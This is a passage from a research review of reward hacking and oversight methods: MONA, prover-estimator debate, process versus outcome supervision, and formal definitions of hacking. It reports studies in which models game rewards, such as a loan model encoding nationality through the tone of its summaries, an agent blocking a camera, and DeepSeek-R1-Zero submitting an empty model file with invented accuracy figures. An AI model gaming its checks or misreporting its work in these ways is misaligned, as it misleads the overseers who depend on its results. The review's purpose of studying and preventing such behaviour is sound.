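| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under ordinary training, the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA removes the incentive to prefer them, even though the overseer never noticed that they were trivial, but it doesn't penalise them. If the scoring model slightly favoured simple tests, for example because they were easier to verify, MONA would reinforce them too.

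### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. For the programming tasks, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. It was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement they told it that it was a bad programmer. With ordinary training, its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA produced better programs with a lower measured reward, so a designer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the wrong method.

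In the second experiment, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

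Ordinary training pushed the model above that limit. Its summaries almost never triggered the penalty, but they described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The model then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. But the penalty may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the results were almost the same.

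The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple agent on a 4×4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would register the box and end the episode. Each box earned a reward of 1, so an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in two and earn twice as much. The overseer's forecast came from a policy that did the task as intended. The agent also did the task as intended when trained one step at a time, but it learned to block the camera when training took more future steps into account. Adding random errors to the forecast made the agent less reliable, and with very large errors it blocked the camera more often than with no forecast. In a later test, training with MONA removed the behaviour from a policy that already blocked the camera.

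*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a small independent follow-up that covers only Camera Dropbox. Heath used the original team's published data to recalculate the results for a neural-network version of the agent. This confirms the reported figures but is not an independent training run. Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with one learned from examples of intended and hacking behaviour.

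| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecast | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned forecast | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely pushes in even one box has little chance of pushing in two. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and notes that longer training could either improve performance or lead to hacking.

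### What the overseer has to know

MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, because human experts did not foresee the move's value. They considered MONA unnecessary for early 2025 systems and developed it for future agents whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate.

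The overseer's forecast must also not depend on what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the forecast for the summary. The hack returned, and the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to decide by nationality. MONA also rules out the automatic labels that many process reward models (PRMs) learn from, because those labels depend on final answers.

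A forecast that accurately predicts a flawed reward can teach the agent to hack it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the forecast equals the highest return obtainable from the next state, which is also the ideal potential in reward shaping. But if the reward is flawed, that policy may be the hack. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who predicted the measured reward perfectly would teach the agent to block the camera. The forecast was safe there because the researchers calculated it from a corrected reward, which penalised the second box.

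Farquhar and colleagues describe a more realistic version of this problem, in which the overseer of the loan model consults a prediction market where traders bet on how much reward each summary will lead to. Some traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was useful. The safest forecast is the overseer's own judgement of whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, but it is also the most restrictive.

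Even with a good forecast, MONA only removes the incentive to prepare a hack. An agent may still take a preparatory step because it looks useful for another reason, then discover at the next step that it can exploit the result.

### Splitting a question until a person can check it

If a question is too hard for a person to judge, they can divide it into smaller questions. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this called iterated amplification, which Beth Barnes, who worked on such methods with him, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task and gives parts of it to the model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. Each repetition adds a level of delegation. If every question splits into ten, three levels are enough for a question with 1,000 small parts.

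The proposal relies on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by combining many small pieces of reasoning, each done with little knowledge of the rest. If so, a person could in principle check the answer to a very hard question by checking every small part.

Checking every part takes a lot of work, so in 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models debate the answer and pursue only the part they disagree on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the program.

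The shortcut works only if the objecting model can locate the mistake. The early theory guaranteed this by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which claim is wrong.

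Factoring large numbers gives an example. Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, and a dishonest debater wants to show that N is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. A standard test quickly shows that N is not prime, so one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But finding the false claim would reveal roughly where the factor lies, and repeating this on ever smaller ranges would factor N, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

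The honest debater can say only that each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so an argument whose every part is nearly certain would probably be wrong. But the claims need not be independent, and the same 99.9% is compatible with very different conclusions:

| How the errors are related | Each claim is true | All 1,000 claims are true |
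|---|---|---|
| Either all claims are true or all are false | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Errors are independent | 99.9% | 37% |
| Exactly one claim is false | 99.9% | 0% |

The factoring argument belongs in the last row. A judge who checks ten of its claims at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have a single flaw, ten checks that find no error would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 50.3%.

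Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle the factoring example itself, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and give the argument little weight. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine them. In two unfinished honest arguments, each already about 30 claims long, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between 96% likely and almost certain.

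A debater can construct a flawed argument without knowing where the error is. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim supports their answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer will usually have relied on several false claims that nobody has identified. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

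If a model were rewarded for winning debates, doing this would be reward hacking that exploits how the task is divided. But the evidence comes from human debaters, and Barnes and Christiano did not train a model that learned to do it.

### Betting on probabilities

One response is to write out the full argument so that nothing stays hidden. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen et al. (2024) describe debates in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, but note that the debaters must spell out every step in a form that people can judge. This gives up the main advantage of following a single branch.

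Their newer method, prover-estimator debate, keeps the shortcut but no longer requires the opponent to find the error. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability for each answer. The prover earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from these probabilities.
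2. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how their errors are related.
3. The program checks whether these probabilities fit the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim. If they don't, the prover gains reward by having correctly predicted whether the earlier number was too high or too low, and loses reward if it predicted the wrong direction.
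4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the factoring example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a probability of 99.9% and the whole argument has a probability of zero, so the numbers are consistent. Suppose the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 if the claim is true and loses 0.999 if it is false, so on average it earns

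0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

Betting that 99.9% is too high also has an average return of zero. A prover that can't locate the error any better than the estimator can has nothing to gain by hiding it.

The general method would be impractical with 1,000 subclaims at once, though. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide the argument over several levels.

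### Arguments that survive a few errors

An honest prover also has to be able to win. Suppose all 1,000 claims are true, but the estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The prover can pick any claim and correctly bet that 99.9% is too low, but it gains only 0.001 because the estimator has spread a complete rejection of the argument over so many claims that each error is tiny.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 claims has ρ = 1,000, because an error rate of 0.001 per claim can make it fail every time.

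They contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies found this, the conclusion changes only when a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong. An error rate of 1/4 can therefore change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ = 4.

Under this condition, they prove that a prover that always answers correctly can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average in almost all debates, where d is the number of levels. For any prover, there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to

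(share of correct answers) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. A prover that answers correctly half the time therefore earns at most about half as much as one that is always right. This upper limit holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable. Instability can make an honest prover lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one win.

Stability also determines how much training is needed. With three levels of ten subclaims each, an argument that needs every claim has ρ = 10, so the first useful signal takes on the order of 10³ = 1,000 debates, no better than picking claims at random. With ρ = 4, it takes on the order of 4³ = 64 debates.

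The first version of the proof, from June 2025, had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

### What the proof leaves open

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, is a shorter account of the method. In the discussion below it, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that the method doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, whereas the method rejects both. The method also excludes mathematical proofs, in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest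 on evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving hope to find stable arguments where many independent pieces of evidence support the same claim. But the judge would then need a reason to believe that the evidence is independent, since ten news reports that all rely on one witness could all be wrong if that witness is wrong.

The proof also assumes that the two models have similar knowledge. Irving explains in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments that it understands and the estimator does not. Systematic errors by the human judge are another open problem.

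Finally, the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof's procedure for constructing the estimator requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it on the questions debate is meant for.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both models on questions about long texts, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

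Guan and Hou write that the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but their measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned anything. Its behaviour stayed very close to the starting model's, and it received at most 20 updates in the main run. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their experiment shows that the method is hard to get working with small models, but it provides little evidence about whether the theory is right.

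### Judging a part by its place in the whole

An inspector has to look at the ten trivial tests together, rather than one by one, to judge whether a program that passes them all would work. Barnes and Christiano found the same problem in their debates, where a dishonest debater could combine true claims into a misleading argument. They added a separate question to each round about which answer the claims supported overall, so that the honest debater could challenge the inference itself.

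MONA makes this question less urgent because the model isn't rewarded, when it writes tests, for how easy they will be to pass. But the overseer then has to judge how useful each step will be. For long arguments, the checker needs to know how errors in the claims are related and how many errors the conclusion can withstand. The checker can't learn either from a single claim, even by judging that claim perfectly.

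MONA and prover-estimator debate do not replace each other. MONA prevents only hacks that span several steps, so it offers no protection if a model writes an entire obfuscated argument in one step. Prover-estimator debate takes the rule for combining subclaims as given. If that rule counted a program as correct whenever it passed ten correct tests, an honest debate would approve the program that returns an empty list.

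Making the parts smaller has a drawback in both settings. Smaller claims are easier for a person to judge, but an argument then needs more of them, and its conclusion depends more on how their errors combine. Under MONA, shorter steps give the agent less opportunity to hack within a single step, such as by writing a program that lists the expected test results. But the agent then relies more on the overseer's forecasts to connect one step with the next. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately.

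## Is rewarding steps safer than rewarding results alone?

An overseer who approves each step, as in MONA, applies the older idea of judging how a model works as well as what it produces. Researchers call feedback on each step process supervision and feedback on the final result outcome supervision, and many expected process supervision to be safer. Experiments provide good support for using it to choose between finished answers. The case for training on step rewards is much weaker, because a policy can exploit poor checks on steps as well as on results.

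### The case for steps

Feedback on steps shows where a solution went wrong. If a ten-step solution fails at step seven, outcome supervision penalizes all ten steps, while process supervision can still reward the first six. Process supervision can also catch bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Because people have to understand a step before they can approve it, training stays closer to methods they endorse.

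In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) add an argument about manipulation. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it. MONA relies on the same reasoning, and both approaches need ratings that do not depend on later results.

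### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model repeatedly wrote many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers chose a final answer by taking a vote among 96 solutions or by using a learned scorer. People then checked solutions with right answers for wrong steps.

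| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome scorer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions, then a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
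| Human solutions, then an outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows support the case for rewarding steps. Both models got a similar number of answers right, but the one trained on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days.

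The lower rows are less favourable to rewarding steps. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers alone still made few reasoning errors. The lowest error rates came from an outcome scorer trained only on whether final answers were right. Its judgments matched human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad behaviour in other domains can help a system get a good result. The differences between the last four rows are too small to rank the methods. For example, the 3.8% for the PRM becomes 0.5% if both human raters have to find an error and 7.1% if one is enough.

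*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage on harder problems. The researchers trained a PRM on about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. They scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, which they calculated by multiplying the PRM's probabilities for the individual steps. When they used this score to choose among many solutions from a model based on GPT-4, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

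The two scorers had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision again outperformed outcome supervision. They describe process supervision as "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiments could not show whether that model would learn to exploit the PRM.

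Their labelling work gives one reason for caution. In an early phase, people rated several suggestions for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. The labellers marked such steps neutral, and the best-performing version of the PRM's score counted neutral steps as good. This does little harm when the PRM ranks finished attempts by a model that already works towards a solution, but training a policy on the same score would give it little incentive to make progress.

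### Why ranking is easier than training

Choosing the best of N solutions makes any particular kind of solution at most N times as likely. Suppose a model writes a certain exploit once in a million attempts. A scorer that picks the best of 1,860 solutions will then pick the exploit at most 0.19% of the time, even if it always rates the exploit highest.

Training can give a model millions of chances to find an exploit. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in total. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would appear about five times even if training never made it more common. But if the exploit scores well, each update makes it more likely to appear in later answers, where it can earn reward again.

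This may explain why PRMs have worked better for ranking answers than for training. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that PRMs are often better than outcome scorers at choosing between answers to multi-step problems when reliable step labels are available. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, because outcome rewards can do better there and PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking.

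Uesato and colleagues trained a model against a process reward model (PRM) and reported no collapse, but their method applied limited optimization pressure. At each step, the model wrote 96 candidates and continued from the one with the highest score. It then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. They ran only five rounds and kept the best one. They also treated each step as a separate episode, so the model could not raise its total reward by adding steps.

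### The case against a learned step scorer

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

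DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) useful for ranking answers and guiding searches, but judged that their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. It gave no measurements from its failed attempts and warned that they do not prove the approach cannot work.

The third objection also applies to learned models that score results. DeepSeek avoided these too for reasoning tasks, but for general requests it scored finished responses with a learned model of human preferences. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In ScalePRM, however, training on a learned model's verdicts on whole solutions gave slightly better results than training on known answers, once format rules had blocked an exploit.

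One hypothesis is that rewarding steps is riskier because each added reward is another one a policy could exploit, and a weakness in any one of them is enough. If each of five rewards independently had a 10% chance of containing a serious weakness, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did.

Some designers work as if adding rewards gave a policy more opportunities for hacking. In Lean4AgenticRL, Wang and colleagues made their reward for individual tool calls either zero or negative, so that the policy could not gain from it. Yet this additional reward reduced hacking by penalising empty commands, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. What a reward encourages or penalises may therefore matter more than how many rewards there are. A proper test would vary the number of rewards while keeping their quality the same, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

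### Outcome rewards are hacked too

A correct final answer can also be a poor measure of what designers want. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers reached by shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or searching numerically, on problems that called for a derivation. They collected eleven models' solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, 3,528 in total. A panel of language models judged the solutions, and no model judged its own.

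The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among correct answers to hard problems, the share that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These rates are uncertain. On a sample labelled by experts, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But with these error rates, the panel undercounts only if more than about 30% of solutions use shortcuts. If 10% did, the panel would flag 21%. False alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing.

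The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested primes near it and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer is right, even though the solution may not show the skill the problem was meant to test.

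The study also tested finished models, so it cannot show that outcome rewards taught them to take shortcuts. GPT-4.1, included as a deliberately weak comparison, used shortcuts the most. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini used them less than older ones.

The findings do not support step rewards either. Ren and colleagues point out that a shortcut may consist of valid steps. A model can guess a formula and correctly check that it fits the numbers in the question without ruling out other formulas. A PRM that looks for the first wrong step may find none in such a solution.

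The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 tool-using models long tasks, such as cleaning data and then training a small model on it, in a workspace where they could cheat. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was only 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model as R1-Zero.

R1-Zero learned only from rewards for correct answers and format, so this gap fits the view that outcome rewards encourage exploits. The gap does not prove that view, because the later training of the two models also differed in other ways. Exploits also became more common when the honest solution took more work. On harder versions of the tasks, the exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

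Skipping or faking intermediate work was the most common exploit, at 31% of the total. In one task, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. Asking for evidence of each stage would not prevent this if the checks were equally shallow. Stronger checks and restricted access to files reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

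### Letting a program check the steps

Designers can also check steps with programs instead of learned scorers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which takes this approach, points out that a PRM brings back the weakness that training on checkable answers had removed, because the PRM only predicts whether a step is good. Its method checks each step against a contract that a program derives from the step's declared input and output types. If a step's declared output is a list of dates, for example, a program can check that the step returned one. Such a check needs no human labels and is not affected by persuasive wording.

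But the list may contain the wrong dates, or the task may not need dates at all. A Lean proof of a useless lemma has the same problem. Lean checks exactly whether the proof is correct, but the designers want lemmas that are useful.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small grid worlds where a program calculates both the reward the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In one, a boat earns reward for entering arrow tiles around a circuit, and GPT-5-mini ended one episode by stepping on and off a single tile. When Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Assigning credit more precisely to individual actions did not solve the problem, because more precise feedback helps only if the reward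 matches what the designers want.

Programs also cannot check everything, and Lean4AgenticRL still relies on language models for part of the work. Wang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review that part in 1,200 runs. It found errors in 8.0% of the formal conditions, 6.2% of the matches between actions and stages, and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The researchers checked 180 of these reviews by hand and found one mistake.

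Despite these errors, training improved results. On a very hard task called regex-chess, three successive versions of the model failed and received the same outcome reward of −1, but they completed two, four and then five stages. The next version solved the task. In this case, the stage rewards tracked progress that the outcome reward could not show, although this is a single example chosen by the researchers.

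An average error rate does not show whether a policy is learning to exploit the errors. Stage rewards were most often wrong because the judge could read only about 16,000 tokens at a time and missed part of the evidence. A policy might take advantage of this limit by filling a stage with long output, but Wang and colleagues report no such case.

### Paying for steps only when the result is right

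Another compromise is to withhold step rewards unless the final result is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to gate step-level feedback for GRPO, because policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic errors in them. This kind of condition removes the reward for discussing a problem without solving it. It also worked in ParaAgent, where plans that left out necessary tools no longer received any reward.

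Rewarding steps only when the result is correct does not ensure that the steps produced the result. DeepEyesV2 earned a bonus for empty code blocks under such a rule. The rule also does not catch the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues describe. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus half the share of steps that a process reward model approves. A model that guesses a formula and correctly checks it against the numbers in the question can earn the full 1.5, as can a model that derives the formula.

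The rule also provides no training signal on problems the model never solves. Lean4AgenticRL restores that signal by giving smaller stage rewards for failed attempts, but this also restores some of the incentive to fake progress.

### Does dividing a task more finely reduce hacking?

In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) make a much stronger claim for steps, reporting that dividing tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced reward hacking by 34% in embodied AI systems, such as robots. Their system has a planner, a coordinator and executors, each a small language model similar to GPT-2, a 2019 model.

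The experiment does not support a conclusion about robots. Sahoo and Junkin trained the system on 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF and tested it on 50 more. They describe no robot, simulated world or physical task. HH-RLHF records which of two chatbot replies people preferred, so it contains no subgoals for an agent to reach and no sensors for it to fool.

The measurements are also too weak to support the claim for text. Each type of hacking had between 0 and about 25 test samples. With 25 samples, chance alone could easily produce a fall from 12 cases to 8, a reduction of a third. The system assigned the types using thresholds on its own internal activity and detection scores, not by observing an agent exploit a reward. One measure of hacking risk was 1 minus a consistency score, but the consistency score was 0.164 for every test sample, so the measure could not distinguish hacked cases from normal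 ones.

Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the number of steps is only correlated with hacking, and that the correlation might reflect limits on the model's capacity. To test whether the number of steps affects hacking, researchers would need to give an agent that takes actions a task with a known exploit, then vary the number of subgoals while keeping the model the same.

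## How can an exploit be told from genuine progress?

Formal definitions of reward hacking compare entire reward functions or entire policies. To judge a single step, researchers need a finer measure, such as how much the step improves the chance of success, and usually experiments too.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change that raises the return under the proxy (the reward used in training) never lowers it under the true reward.

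Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. If it earns only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

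Even the first reward fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the trivial cases where both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

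The proof is simplest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which policy to follow. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and the robot can toss the coin to choose between them. Under each reward, any other policy is worth the same as a toss with some chance of choosing the best policy. Suppose that chance is 60% under the true reward and 80% under the proxy. A toss with a 70% chance is then better than this policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two chances must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

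The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a related theorem that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment only if a designer can turn one into the other by potential-based shaping, by multiplying it by a positive number, or by shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. A designer who adds any other kind of intermediate reward to a correct outcome reward therefore gets a hackable total, unless the total is constant and so useless for training.

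Many rewards that are hackable in this sense do no harm in practice, such as the reward for eating pellets in Pacman. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that earn little proxy reward but happen to be excellent, and training on the proxy is unlikely to find these. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

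### When a good proxy stops working

Designers usually choose a reward because it accompanies success in the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

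In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. The autonomous cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramp stood still. The true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. The correlation didn't hold here because it came from ordinary traffic, where human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

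Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. In the traffic simulation, this raised the true return to −1,150, better than the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in individual actions, as language model training usually does, gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalising changes in the situations reached gave −47,600. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in each action, but it can eventually move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

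By this definition, the small model that Gao and colleagues trained on summed step scores hacked its reward, because it became less accurate than before training. But the definition can miss an exploit when the policy improves overall. The Lean4AgenticRL model that satisfied its judge with empty commands still solved more tasks than before training, so it would not count as having hacked its reward.

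### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose a measure for single steps:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before the step

A program can estimate this chance from many continuations, as it does when labeling steps for a PRM. Suppose the chance is 0.30 at the start. The table compares rewarding progress with rewarding the chance itself.

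| Step | Chance afterwards | Reward for progress | Reward for the chance itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Finds the right equation | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.55 |
| Makes an arithmetic error | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.20 |

When Setlur and colleagues used the chance of success itself as a step reward, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a problem doesn't make it easier to solve, but the model still received a reward equal to the chance of success it already had. Only one of the four solutions they print ends with the right answer. In another, the model gives −2 for an expression that equals −12.

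The chance of success is still useful for deciding which unfinished attempt to continue. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore uses both this chance, which it calls promise, and the progress from one step to the next.

Progress also depends on what counts as success. If success means passing an automatic check, an agent that reads the checking program makes progress, because it becomes more likely to pass. Separating exploits from real work requires measuring progress by the chance of achieving the true objective.

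### Whose chance, and how certain?

The chance of success depends on who finishes the task. Suppose the finisher makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the finisher's chance is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

The next table shows how much progress the same kind of step makes on an easier and a harder problem. In both, the step makes a single attempt about 1.8 times as likely to succeed.

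| Finisher | Easier problem, from 0.30 to 0.55 | Harder problem, from 0.003 to 0.0055 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 4 attempts | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 32 attempts | 0.00001 | 0.070 |

With 32 attempts, the finisher solves the easier problem almost regardless of the step, so the step seems worthless. On the harder problem, a single attempt nearly always fails, so a stronger finisher is needed to detect much progress. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used such estimates to guide a search for solutions. Four attempts worked better than two or 32.

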